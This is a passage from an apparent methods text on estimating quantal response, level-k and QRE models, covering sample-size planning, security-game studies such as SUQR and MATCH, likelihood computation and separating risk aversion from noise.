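Having each person make more choices shrinks only the second term. With Δ = 1, an average λ of 1 and σ = 0.5, fifty people making ten choices each give a standard error of 0.12, compared with 0.10 for 500 independent choices. The standard error falls to 0.10 if each person makes twice as many choices, and to 0.09 if there are twice as many people. With unlimited choices from the same fifty people, it would still be 0.07.

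Recruiting another person costs more than collecting another choice, though, because each new person needs instructions and a show-up fee. If recruiting a person costs as much as *R* extra choices, the most efficient design has each person make about $\sqrt{R/(\sigma^2\Delta^2p(1-p))}$ choices. With *R* = 20 and the values above, that is 20 choices. This number doesn't depend on the budget, so a bigger budget should pay for more people rather than longer sessions.

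Ten or twenty choices are still too few to estimate each person's λ separately. When λΔ = 1, about one person in 23 picks the better action in all ten of ten choices, which makes the estimate of λ infinite. About one in ten picks it five times or fewer, which makes the estimate zero or negative.

### The share of a type

Suppose that 20% of the population reason at level 2 and an analyst wants to estimate that share from 50 players. If the analyst classified every player correctly, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or about 0.06. If the analyst instead misclassified 20% of the players of each type, the share who appear to be level 2 would average 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A larger sample would reduce the standard error but leave the estimate centred on 0.32.

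An analyst who knows the error rate can correct for it by subtracting 0.2 from the observed share and dividing by 0.6, but the division also raises the standard error to about 0.11. A 95% interval around 0.2 then includes zero, so a sample of 50 players could not establish that level-2 players exist. It would take about 190 players to match the precision that 50 players would give without classification errors.

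More games help here because the analyst misreads fewer players' types. If the analyst reads each player's type in five games, with independent errors, and takes the majority reading, the error rate falls from 20% to 6% and the standard error falls to 0.07. Beyond five games, only adding players lowers the standard error much. Misreading is much more common in a game that separates the types poorly. In the running game with quantal players at λ = 0.1, one choice from each of 50 people, counted as M or not M, would give an estimate of the share of level 2 with a standard error of about 0.23.

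### When beliefs must be estimated too

Suppose the player expects the opponent to choose a certain action with probability *q*, and the analyst has to estimate both *q* and λ. The payoff gap is 4*q* − 1 in game 1, 2*q* in game 2 and 3 − 4*q* in game 3. If *q* is one half, the gap is 1 in all three games. No single game can identify λ, because choices in each game depend only on the product of λ and the payoff gap, which is λ(4*q* − 1) in game 1.

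Two games can identify it, but the number of choices needed depends heavily on which two are used. With games 1 and 2, a 10% standard error takes about 5,100 choices in total, ten times as many as when beliefs are known, because a higher *q* widens both gaps and so has much the same effect as a higher λ. With games 1 and 3, a higher *q* widens one gap and narrows the other, so 510 choices are enough.

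QRE removes the unknown *q* by assuming that beliefs are correct. For the 100 hypothetical players of the running game, the curvature of the log-likelihood near its peak at λ = 0.06 implies a standard error of about 0.008, or 13% of λ. A quantal level-1 model would give a standard error of about 0.013 at the same λ. The QRE estimate is more precise partly because a change in λ also changes players' predicted beliefs, which moves their predicted choices further. If players' beliefs are wrong, the smaller standard error understates the uncertainty about λ.

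Most models have no convenient formula, so the analyst has to simulate. The analyst picks plausible parameter values, generates choices for the planned number of players in the planned games, and fits the model exactly as in the real analysis. The simulated players should differ from one another as much as real ones are likely to. After several hundred repetitions, the standard deviation of the estimates is the standard error to expect, and the difference between their mean and the true value is the bias. The analyst then repeats the simulation with different numbers of players or games. The simulations should also cover unfavourable parameter values, because the example above needed thirteen times as many choices at λ = 0.25 as at λ = 1.

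The same simulations give the power of a planned test, which is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. With 500 repetitions of the simulation, an estimated power of 0.8 has a standard error of about two percentage points. Bland and colleagues recommend this method for structural models and for deciding whether to add subjects or tasks. They describe a power of 0.8 as the accepted minimum and cite evidence that experiments have rarely reached it.

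### Choosing a target to attack

Security games have supplied some of the largest data sets for models of this kind. In these games, a defender has too few guards for all the targets and commits to covering each one with some probability. An attacker sees these probabilities and picks one target. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a follower moves after observing the leader's strategy. Security games are convenient for estimation because the analyst knows the attacker's beliefs.

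If the defender covers target *t* with probability $x_t$, the attacker's expected payoff there is $x_tP_t+(1-x_t)R_t$, where $R_t$ is the reward for hitting an unguarded target and $P_t$ is the (negative) penalty for meeting a guard. Quantal response puts this payoff into the logit formula. A defender who trusts the model can then choose the best coverage against such an attacker.

In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues (2012) proposed MATCH, which limits the defender's losses from an attacker's errors without modelling those errors. For each point of expected payoff that the attacker gives up by choosing a worse target, the defender may lose at most β points. They set β to 1 and compared MATCH with the quantal response strategy in a game with eight targets and three guards, modelled on the terminals of Los Angeles airport. On Mechanical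 Turk, 363 people played 8,823 games with 104 sets of payoffs. Among the 100 newly selected sets, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and the quantal response strategy in six.

A badly estimated λ could have caused this. Pita and colleagues re-estimated λ separately for 15 of the 42 sets that MATCH had won, using about 40 players in each. The estimates ran from 0.01 to 1.39, with a standard deviation of 0.40. Sampling error explains only part of that spread. For example, if the expected payoffs of the chosen targets had a standard deviation of one point, 40 choices would give a standard error of 0.16. When 41 people played against the updated strategies, MATCH still did significantly better in eight sets and worse in none. A goodness-of-fit test also rejected quantal response in all 15 sets. More players in each game would have made the estimates of λ more precise, but would not have corrected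 the model.

### A different utility function

Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, suggested that attackers do choose noisily, but that expected value is not what drives their choices. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced it with a weighted sum of the numbers on the screen. In their subjective utility quantal response (SUQR) model, the attacker picks target *t* with probability

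$$q_t=\frac{\exp(w_1x_t+w_2R_t+w_3P_t)}{\sum_{s}\exp(w_1x_s+w_2R_s+w_3P_s)}$$

The model has no separate λ, because multiplying λ by a constant and dividing the weights by the same constant would not change the model's predictions. The weights estimated from 33 people who played ten games were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. With these weights, ten more percentage points of coverage cut the odds of an attack by 63%, and 2.7 extra points of reward offset that effect.

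Suppose one target has 50% coverage, a reward of 8 and a penalty of −2, and another has 30% coverage, a reward of 4 and a penalty of −6. Their expected payoffs are 3 and 1. Ordinary quantal response with λ = 0.76, an earlier estimate for this game, predicts that people attack the first target 4.6 times as often as the second. SUQR predicts a ratio of only 1.1 because it gives more weight to the first target's heavier coverage.

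Estimating SUQR's three weights takes more data than estimating one λ, especially since defenders tend to guard the most valuable targets. If the correlation between coverage and reward is 0.8 across the likely choices, separating their weights takes about 2.8 times as many choices as when they are uncorrelated. Even so, the weights estimated from 33 people predicted well. In 100 other sets of payoffs, a goodness-of-fit test did not reject SUQR in 51, compared with eight for ordinary quantal response. With a few dozen choices per game, the test detects only large errors, so SUQR may well be wrong in many of the 51, but this limitation applies to both models.

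Nguyen and colleagues then tested a defender strategy based on SUQR against MATCH in 22 sets of payoffs. The table shows the number of differences significant at the 5% level and includes the earlier results for ordinary quantal response.

| Model behind the defender's strategy | Attackers | Model better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, λ = 0.75 | 25–42 Mechanical Turk workers per game | 6 | 52 | 42 |
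| Quantal response, λ re-estimated | 41 Mechanical Turk workers | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| SUQR, 8 targets | at least 45 Mechanical Turk workers per game | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR, 8 targets | 27 intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR, 24 targets, weights from 8-target games | 45 Mechanical Turk workers | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| SUQR, 24 targets, weights re-estimated | Mechanical Turk workers | 11 | 10 | 1 |

In all, 547 people played 11,102 games, about 20 each. Many of the 22 tests therefore share players and are not independent. By chance, 22 comparisons between equally good strategies would produce about one significant result, so MATCH's single win in the third row is weak evidence that it is better. The experts, who served in or came from an Israeli intelligence unit, produced more unclear results than the crowd workers, but there were also fewer experts. With 27 people instead of 45, a difference has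 to be about 29% larger to reach significance.

Nguyen and colleagues also chose payoff sets in which the competing methods recommended different coverage, which made clear results more likely. The advantage over MATCH shrank when they gave MATCH SUQR's utility function and a β tuned using the same model. MATCH then won three sets and lost five. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from the better utility function, which either method can use. The last two rows suggest that data from the right kind of game matter too. When they re-estimated the weights from 388 choices in 24-target games, the weight on coverage moved from −9.85 to −15.29.

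### Bounds from learning theory

Computer scientists instead ask how many observations guarantee a given accuracy, whatever the truth is. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2016), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, used the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework to look for a number of attacks that ensures, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the fitted model's expected log-likelihood per attack is within η of the best the model could achieve.

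Their main result concerns a generalised SUQR, which has one weight on coverage and a separate constant for each of *J* targets. The sufficient number of attacks grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\eta^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+J\ln\frac{J}{\eta}\right)$$

Standard SUQR has three weights regardless of the number of targets, *J*, so *J* appears in its bound only inside the logarithm. A far more flexible model assumes only that attack probabilities change smoothly with coverage. Its bound contains the term $J^{J+1}/\eta^J$, which is already enormous for ten targets.

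The full bound is useful for showing how the number of attacks needed grows, but the totals it gives are too large to be practical targets. It includes a factor of 576*M*²/η², where *M* is the width of the range allowed for each target's exponent. With eight targets, *M* = 10, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 500 million attacks. The usual large-sample approximation, which assumes that the model is correct, gives about 80.

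The bound is much larger than the approximation because it has to hold for all parameter values at once, and for every possible attacker and distribution of defender strategies, including ones that no experiment would produce. Each conservative step in the proof also increases the constant. The approximation describes typical samples near one true set of values. It can be too optimistic, particularly if the model is wrong, so simulation is a better guide than either.

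Sinha and colleagues also tested the models on 655 poaching attacks recorded in a Ugandan national park in 2012. As they increased the share of the data used from a quarter to all of it, SUQR's prediction error in a near-worst case fell from 2.81 to 1.8. They describe the decline as proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, but that rule would have halved the error to 1.4. Some of the error evidently does not shrink with more data. They expected two more years of data, which would triple the total, to reduce the error only to 1.64.

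The bounds did not predict which model would do better either. With the park divided into 2,423 cells, the flexible model's bound is extremely large, yet that model predicted the number of attacks in each cell better than SUQR did. SUQR did better on Mechanical Turk data with about 40 attacks against each of 16 defender strategies.

A PAC guarantee covers only situations like those in the data. If the defender always used the same coverage, a model could predict attacks against it very well and still be useless for choosing a better coverage. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data on attacks against many defender strategies rather than many attacks against a few.

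### How three strategies can be enough

Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Three Strategies to Success* that few different defender strategies are strictly needed. They let each target's utility be any straight-line function of its coverage, $u_t(x)=w_tx+c_t$. Under the logit formula, the log ratio of the attack rates on two targets equals the difference between their utilities. With *J* targets, each defender strategy therefore gives *J* − 1 equations. There are 2*J* − 1 unknowns, because adding the same constant to every utility leaves the attack rates unchanged. With eight targets, there are 15 unknowns, so two strategies give too few equations (14), while three give 21.

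The equations must also differ enough to be solved accurately from noisy frequencies. Haghtalab and colleagues require every pair of strategies to cover each target with clearly different probabilities. They also rule out strategies that lie along a straight line. For example, if the first change in strategy moves ten percentage points of coverage from one target to another, and the second moves twenty more between the same two, the third strategy adds too little information about that pair. Every target must also attract a minimum share of attacks, because the analyst cannot estimate the log of a frequency that is almost zero. The attacker must respond only to the current coverage, without learning or planning ahead.

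Under these conditions, the number of attacks needed per strategy grows only polynomially with the number of targets and the desired accuracy. The constants in the proof are again huge. With eight targets, a minimum attack share of 5%, an error of 0.1 in utility and 95% confidence, they imply about three billion attacks per strategy, even if the strategies differ as much as possible. In their simulations with 8 to 16 targets, about 2,000 attacks per strategy kept the error in the predicted attack probabilities at or below 0.02. The error fell much more slowly when the strategies were drawn at random instead of chosen to differ.

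Experiments on people have had far fewer attacks. Haghtalab and colleagues reanalysed two sets of human data with 30 to 50 attacks per game and five defender strategies for each set of payoffs. They fitted the model once to the three most different strategies and once to the three most similar. The three most different strategies gave the better average log-likelihood in 19 of 22 cases in one data set and seven of eight in the other. They ran no significance tests, but 19 or more out of 22 would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand.

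Such results depend on the attacker's mistakes. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, give the example of a follower with one action that always pays 0.9 and another that always pays 1. A perfectly rational follower never picks the first, so the leader learns only that it is worse. A quantal follower with λ = 7.6, a value they take from earlier experiments, picks it about 32% of the time, and the leader can infer the size of the gap from that frequency.

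Wu and colleagues extended the result to Stackelberg games in general. If the leader has *m* actions and knows λ, then *m* suitably different strategies are enough, and the number of observations needed grows only slightly faster than *m* for a given accuracy and minimum choice probability. With an exactly rational follower, earlier methods could need exponentially many observations in the worst case. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) seeks a polynomial bound for this harder problem by holding one player's number of actions fixed. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) studies a leader who faces a quantal follower and chooses actions in order to learn.

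Outside the laboratory, the analyst may not know which strategy the attackers faced. Records from a wildlife park show where rangers went, but not the probabilities behind their patrols. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest treating all the patrols of one winter, for example, as draws from a single randomised strategy. Under their theorem, it is better to divide the records into a few such periods with many attacks in each, provided that the underlying probabilities changed from one period to the next.

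## Computing and maximising the likelihood

The likelihood defined earlier applies when each player makes one choice. Most experiments collect several choices from each person, and the likelihood then depends on what stays the same about that person from game to game. In a level-based model, the person's level stays the same.

### Level-based models

The analyst fits a level-k or quantal level-k model in these steps:

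1. Pick trial values for all the parameters.
2. In each game, compute the choice probabilities of level 0, then level 1, and so on upward.
3. For each player and each level, multiply together the probabilities of the choices that the player made across all the games.
4. Weight each product by the level's population share and add the results, which gives the likelihood of that player's whole record.
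5. Add the logarithms of these sums over all the players.
6. Change the trial values and repeat until the total stops rising.

With $a_{ig}$ for player *i*'s choice in game *g*, the likelihood is

$$L=\prod_i\sum_k\alpha_k\prod_g\Pr(a_{ig}\mid k)$$

The sum over levels must go outside the product over games. Suppose half the population is at level 1 and half at level 2, and everyone plays ten games with two actions each. The two levels prefer different actions in every game, and players make errors 10% of the time. If one player makes level 1's choice in nine games and another makes level 2's choice in nine, each player's set of choices has a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.019.

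Summing over levels separately for each choice would give every choice a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and each record a likelihood of about 0.001. That formula would be right if people drew a new level before every game. It also makes the error rate impossible to estimate here, because with equal shares the probability of each choice is 0.5 whatever the error rate is. The consistency of each person's choices is the evidence that people make few errors, and the per-choice sum ignores it.

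Likelihoods with population shares often have several peaks, so the analyst should start the search for the maximum from many points. In a cognitive hierarchy the likelihood can also jump. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, point out that a small change in τ can switch several levels to a different best response at once. In the running game, level 2 switches from T to M as τ rises past 0.11. A search routine that follows the slope of the likelihood can get stuck at such a jump, so trying a fine grid of τ values is safer.

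### Two routes to a QRE estimate

If everyone has the same λ, the QRE likelihood has no sum over types, and the only data it requires are the number of times players chose each action. But the choice probabilities are difficult to compute because they solve a fixed-point problem. Bland and Turocy compare two ways of dealing with this, using a game from a laboratory experiment by the economist Jack Ochs. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

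| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let *p* be the probability of U and *q* the probability of L. U then pays the row player 5*q* − 1 more than D, and L pays the column player 1 − 2*p* more than R. In a QRE,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\lambda(5q-1),\qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\lambda(1-2p)$$

The only Nash equilibrium is *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.2.

One method is to solve these equations at each λ and pick the solution with the highest likelihood. The analyst starts at λ = 0, where *p* and *q* are both 0.5, and follows the curve of equilibria. At the start, *p* rises by 0.375 per unit of λ and *q* does not change, so a step to λ = 0.5 predicts *p* = 0.69 and *q* = 0.50. This prediction is slightly off the curve, so the analyst uses Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, to correct it to *p* = 0.66 and *q* = 0.46. The analyst then computes the new direction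 of the curve and takes another step, which can be longer if the last correction was small. As λ grows, *p* rises to about 0.73 and then falls back towards 0.5, while *q* falls steadily towards 0.2.

This is a predictor-corrector method. The direction of the curve also gives the slope of the log-likelihood, so finding the maximum takes almost no extra computation. *Computing logit Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Bland, 2023) works through an implementation in R, and the free game-theory package Gambit includes another.

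The other method avoids solving for equilibrium. The analyst plugs the observed frequencies of *p* and *q* into the payoff formulas, treats the resulting payoff gaps as fixed, and fits λ as in an ordinary logit model. The method assumes that players are in a QRE, so their beliefs are correct and the observed frequencies approximate those beliefs.

The table applies both routes to three invented data sets, each with 70 people in each role.

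| Chose U | Chose L | λ from tracing the curve | λ from plugging in frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 42 | 21 | 4.3 | 1.28 |
| 33 | 18 | ∞ | 0 |

The frequencies in the top row are exactly a QRE, and Bland and Turocy prove that the two routes always agree in that case. In the middle row, the plugged-in payoff gaps are 0.5 for the row player and −0.2 for the column player. The best logit fit to those gaps has 65% choosing U and 44% choosing L. The traced curve has 64% choosing U and 23% choosing L, which is closer to the observed 30% for L.

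The frequencies in the bottom row, 47% and 26%, are within sampling error of the Nash equilibrium, and tracing gives an infinite λ. But the plug-in route gives λ = 0, which means purely random play, because most column players chose R even though L was the better reply, given that slightly fewer than half of the row players chose U. Bland and Turocy show that the plug-in route picks the λ at which logit players would earn the same total as the real players did, given the observed frequencies. Here a row and a column player together earned 1.364 on average, less than the 1.386 they would have earned by choosing at random, so the closest match is at λ = 0.

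The same thing happens with Ochs's data, which Bland and Turocy fitted separately for four blocks of periods. The two routes gave similar estimates in the middle blocks (1.57 and 1.52, then 3.31 and 3.34) but different ones in the first (1.86 and 1.01). In the last four periods, the tracing estimate was infinite and the plug-in estimate was zero.

Larger samples reduce the disagreement if the players are in a QRE, but estimates from samples of ordinary size can still be misleading. Bland and Turocy simulated 200 samples of bids in a two-bidder auction with λ = 16, under each of two sets of values for the object on sale. The median estimates were 16.1 and 16.2 with tracing, and 12.9 and 15.0 with the plug-in method. An analyst using the plug-in method could therefore report that bidders were noisier in one treatment when only the values had changed.

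Researchers adopted the plug-in route because it is fast, and Bland and Turocy had both used it in earlier work. Computing an equilibrium can be very hard in the worst case, but they argue that speed is rarely, if ever, a good reason to avoid computing one for a two-player game. Their code traced the curve for an auction with 50 possible values and 100 possible bids in about 20 minutes. The number of combinations of actions grows quickly with the number of players, so they suggest approximating a game with more players by a set of two-player games. This keeps some of the strategic interaction that the plug-in route discards.

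### Grids, branches, scales and boundaries

A simple program might solve for the equilibrium at each λ on a grid by repeated substitution. In Ochs's game, this works only up to a λ of about 1.5. Beyond that, the iterates cycle instead of converging, so the program would never reach the estimates of 2.14 and 4.3 in the table. *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter, recommends predictor-corrector methods for this reason.

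Another common shortcut is to minimise the squared difference between beliefs and the logit responses to them, which is zero at a QRE. Bland and Turocy warn that squaring makes the problem numerically more delicate, and a routine may fail where solving the equations directly would succeed. Even when every point on the grid is correct, a coarse grid can miss the highest peak, because the log-likelihood may have several along the curve.

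In games with several equilibria, there is also a risk of jumping between branches. Suppose both players in a coordination game get 2 if they choose U and L, 1 if they choose D and R, and nothing otherwise. The branch that starts at random play leads to U and L. If 90% of row players chose D and 90% of column players chose R, the best fit on that branch is λ = 0, which would suggest that people chose at random. But the observed frequencies are exactly a QRE at λ = 3.14, on a separate branch.

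That branch exists only for λ above about 3.11. A program that stepped down a grid of λ values, starting each search from the last solution, would find U chosen about 12% of the time near that point and more than 99% of the time just below it. The likelihood would appear to collapse after a tiny change in λ. The program can avoid this by following each curve by distance along it, so that it can turn round where λ reaches its minimum.

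In some games, including symmetric versions of the battle of the sexes, two branches cross. Bland and Turocy note that a sound predictor-corrector program usually continues straight through the crossing, but a common programming error makes it stop there. The sign of the computed direction flips at a crossing, so the program can detect the crossing and explore the other branch too. Bland (2026), in *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation*, proposes a simulation method that can also estimate QRE when there are several equilibria.

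The scale of the payoffs affects both the interpretation of λ and its computation. McKelvey and Palfrey multiplied Ochs's payoffs by about 0.28 for the row player and 1.11 for the column player. In the original units, their estimate of 1.86 for the first block corresponds to a λ of about 0.52 for the row player and 2.07 for the column player. A grid from 0 to 10 suits payoffs this small. With payoffs in the hundreds, nearly every point on the same grid would imply almost perfect best response, and exp(λ*u*) could exceed the largest number the computer can store. Subtracting the highest payoff from every payoff before taking exponentials prevents the overflow without changing the probabilities.

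Zero and infinity are legitimate estimates of λ, but the search can find an infinite estimate only if it includes the Nash equilibrium at the end of the curve. Otherwise the program will return the largest λ it tried, and the analyst may mistake this for an ordinary estimate. A standard error based on the curvature of the log-likelihood is meaningless at either extreme, so it is more useful to report the range of λ values that fit nearly as well. For the bottom row of the table, every λ above about 6.7 has a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the maximum, the usual cut-off for a 95% interval. The data therefore rule out very noisy play but can't distinguish a λ of 10 from perfect best response.

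### Bayesian fitting

Bayesian fitting starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which parameter values the analyst finds plausible before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data. Software usually approximates the posterior by drawing thousands of parameter values from it. A prior on λ also keeps the estimates finite, although it strongly influences the result for anyone who made no errors.

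Levels of reasoning cause a technical problem because they are whole numbers. Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian estimation, follows the slope of the posterior, and a whole-number parameter has no slope. *Application* solves this by averaging over the levels instead of sampling them. For each player it adds up the likelihoods at levels 1 to 5, weighted by their prior probabilities, exactly as in the sum over levels above. The result is smooth in the other parameters. Bayes' rule then recovers the probability that the player is at each level:

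$$\Pr(k\mid a_i)=\frac{\psi_k\prod_g\Pr(a_{ig}\mid k)}{\sum_{j}\psi_{j}\prod_g\Pr(a_{ig}\mid j)}$$

Here $\psi_k$ is the prior probability of level *k*. In the example with ten games and equal priors, a player who makes level 1's choice six times and level 2's four times is 81 times as likely to be at level 1 as at level 2. A player who makes each choice five times is equally likely to be at either level, so the average level is 1.5. No player in the model reasons at level 1.5, so the analyst should report the probabilities along with the average.

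The chapter then estimates the population shares $\psi_k$ from all 88 of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's subjects together. The estimates are 57% for level 1, 25% for level 2 and 18% for levels 3 to 5 combined. These shares affect how individuals are classified. If someone's choices fit levels 1 and 2 equally well, the odds are now 2.3 to 1 in favour of level 1.

As in Healy and Park's model, some choices are exact best responses (about a third here) and the others are logit choices. For the logit choices, λ is 0.007 per point, so an option worth 100 points less is half as likely to be chosen. The chapter's prior gave λ a 95% chance of being between 0.01 and 2, and the estimate falls below that range. With 1,408 choices, the data could outweigh a poorly centred prior. With one person's 16 choices, the prior would matter much more, so the analyst should refit the model with a different prior to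 see whether the conclusions change.

### Players with different precisions

An analyst can assume one λ for everyone, estimate one for each player, or estimate a distribution of λ across the population. With ten or twenty choices per person, separate estimates are often infinite or zero. A distribution avoids this, because the data from all the players inform its mean and spread. If *f*(λ) is the distribution, for example a lognormal one, the likelihood is

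$$L=\prod_i\int\Big[\prod_g\Pr(a_{ig}\mid\lambda)\Big]f(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

This has the same form as the sum over levels, except that the type is continuous instead of a whole number. The integral is again outside the product over games, because each person has the same λ in every game.

Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proved that when players with different values of λ choose between two actions, fitting a single λ to all of them underestimates their average. Suppose half the players have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 2, so the average is 1.25. The table shows how often they pick the better action and the single λ that would match the population's overall frequency.

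| Payoff gap | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | Whole population | Single λ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 60% | 56% | 1.24 |
| 1 | 62% | 88% | 75% | 1.11 |
| 5 | 92% | nearly 100% | 96% | 0.65 |

The estimate is close to the average when the gap is small, but moves towards the noisier half's λ when the gap is large, because that half then makes nearly all the mistakes. In Golman's simulations with more than two actions, the estimate was below the average in 93% of 8,013 trials and was 85% of the average overall.

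A single λ estimated in one game may therefore predict badly in another, even if each player's λ stays the same. Golman gives an example from an experiment in which one action paid 1 more than the other whatever the opponent did, and 90% of subjects chose it. A single λ of 2.2 fits this exactly. So does an even mixture of players with λ just above 1.39 and players who almost never make mistakes. If the payoffs were a hundred times smaller, the 1.39 group would choose almost at random, but players with a sufficiently high λ would still almost always choose correctly. Data from one payoff gap can't distinguish these populations, which is another reason to include gaps of several sizes.

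No other value of λ would fix the problem, because a mixture of logit players does not follow the logit formula. That formula can be derived by adding random noise to each action's payoff, independently and from the same distribution, and having the player pick the action with the highest total. *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* (Golman, 2011) describes the population's behaviour as that of one "representative" player. If individuals differ in how noisy they are and there are four or more actions, no independent, identically distributed noise can produce that player's choices. A careless person is careless about every action, so across the population the noise on different actions is not independent. The representative player still chooses better actions more often than worse ones, which is the basic idea of quantal response.

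Rogers and colleagues built these differences into the equilibrium. In their heterogeneous QRE, each player has a λ drawn from a distribution that everyone knows, and responds quantally to the average behaviour of the population. For each trial distribution, the analyst computes the choice probabilities at many values of λ, averages them, and searches for a fixed point, where players' responses to the averages produce the same averages. They also define a truncated version, in which each player is unaware that others' λ may exceed a limit that depends on the player's own λ. The cognitive hierarchy model is a limiting case of this version.

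They fitted the models to 17 games played by 74 students. Allowing λ to vary across players did not significantly improve the fit of QRE in any single game. When the parameters had to be the same in all 17 games, allowing this variation improved the log-likelihood from −1,192 to −1,183, a highly significant difference in their test. Golman's result would lead us to expect this, because one λ can approximate a mixed population fairly well in one game but not across games with different payoff gaps.

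However, their likelihood used only the total number of people choosing each action, so it could not use the most direct evidence of differences between people, which is whether the same people made mistakes in game after game. It also treated the 1,210 choices as independent, so the test probably overstates the significance. When *Application* used whole individual records and let both noise parameters vary between people, the estimated share at level 1 rose only from 57% to 60%. Differences in noise seem to have little effect on the estimated levels in those data, but an analyst can learn this only by fitting the larger model.

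### Standard errors clustered by player

The standard error based on curvature is too small if the model uses one λ for people who really differ. A clustered standard error instead treats each player's record as one observation. For a single parameter it is

$$SE=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}{C}$$

Here $s_i$ is the slope of player *i*'s log-likelihood at the estimate, summed over all of that player's choices, and *C* is the size of the curvature of the total log-likelihood. With several parameters, matrices replace these numbers.

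Suppose 50 people each make ten choices with a payoff gap of 1 and pick the better action 73% of the time, so the estimated λ is about 1. The slope of each person's log-likelihood at that estimate is their number of better choices minus 7.3. If the choices were independent, the slopes would have a variance of about 2 across people, and the standard error would be 0.10. If the variance is 4, because some people are much more careful than others, the clustered standard error is 0.14. If each person made either the better choice in all ten games or the worse choice in all ten, it would be 0.32, the same as for 50 independent choices in total.

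With few players, the clustered formula tends to give standard errors that are too small. The analyst can instead resample whole players with replacement, refit the model to each new sample, and use the spread of the estimates as the standard error. In the plug-in route, the observed frequencies are estimates too, so the analyst recomputes them for each new sample.

A model that gives each player a level or a λ accounts for much of this correlation, so ordinary and clustered standard errors should be close. A large gap between them suggests that people differ in some way the model leaves out. Clustering widens the confidence interval but doesn't change the estimate. In the example with precisions of 0.5 and 2 and a payoff gap of 5, adding players would narrow the interval around 0.65 rather than around the average precision of 1.25.

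## Separating utility from noise

Most estimates of λ so far treat each payoff point as one unit of utility. If players don't value money this way, an analyst who sees them pass up the better-paying action cannot immediately tell whether they made a mistake or disliked the risk.

No amount of data can determine the scale of utility and λ separately, because doubling every utility and halving λ leaves the logit formula's predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore normalise utility by fixing its zero and its unit by convention. A common choice gives the lowest payoff in the experiment a utility of 0 and the highest a utility of 1. With this choice, λ measures how strongly players respond to the difference in utility between the lowest and highest payoffs.

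Estimates of λ are hard to compare, even within one data set, unless utilities are put on a common scale. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 100, and utility equals the payoff in one model and the payoff's square root in another. Utility then has a range of 100 in the first model and 10 in the second, so a λ of 0.1 in the first implies the same response to the difference between the lowest and highest payoffs as a λ of 1 in the second.

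Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, estimated a normalised λ of 7.5 for players in Vienna, close to the 6.67 from an earlier experiment with a similar game. Their payoffs ran from 8 to 48, so with linear utility 7.5 amounts to about 0.19 per unit of money. Normalisation only sets the units of utility, so if the highest payoff is €50 in one experiment and €5 in another, equal values of λ do not show that players would be equally careful with the same amount of money.

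### Risk aversion or mistakes

The shape of the utility function affects behaviour, but it may be impossible to estimate from one game. Suppose a safe action pays 40, and a risky one pays 100 or 0 depending on which of two actions the opponent takes. The opponent takes each action half the time, and players know this. The risky action pays 50 on average, but only 60% of players choose it. The table shows three combinations of λ and the utility exponent that fit this 60% exactly, with utility normalised from 0 to 1.

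| Exponent | λ | Choose risky when safe pays 40 | Choose risky when safe pays 20 | Safe payoff that splits players evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 4.1 | 60% | 77% | 50 |
| 0.85 | 9.9 | 60% | 92% | 44 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 60% | 99% | 42 |

The players in the top row are imprecise and indifferent to risk. Those in the bottom row are five times as precise, but they dislike risk enough to find the two actions almost equally good. A second game with a safe payoff of 20 separates them easily. Noise affects how quickly choices change as the safe payoff changes, while risk aversion moves the point at which players split evenly. The games should therefore include safe payoffs on both sides of where that point is likely to be.

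If a game has only two payoffs, normalisation fixes the utility of both. Risk aversion then cannot affect the predicted choices, which makes such games useful for measuring noise alone.

A game with three actions gives two independent frequencies, which may be enough to solve for both λ and the exponent, provided the logit formula is right. Haile and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected QRE with independent and identically distributed errors, then fitted the data by adding risk aversion. The players may have been risk-averse, or the extra parameter may have compensated for a wrong assumption about the error distribution.

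### Errors that can explain anything

The random errors that logit adds to expected payoffs are independent across actions and identically distributed. Haile and colleagues proved that if the analyst drops either assumption, QRE can exactly match any choice frequencies in a single finite normal-form game, provided every action has positive probability. This holds even if the errors must have mean zero.

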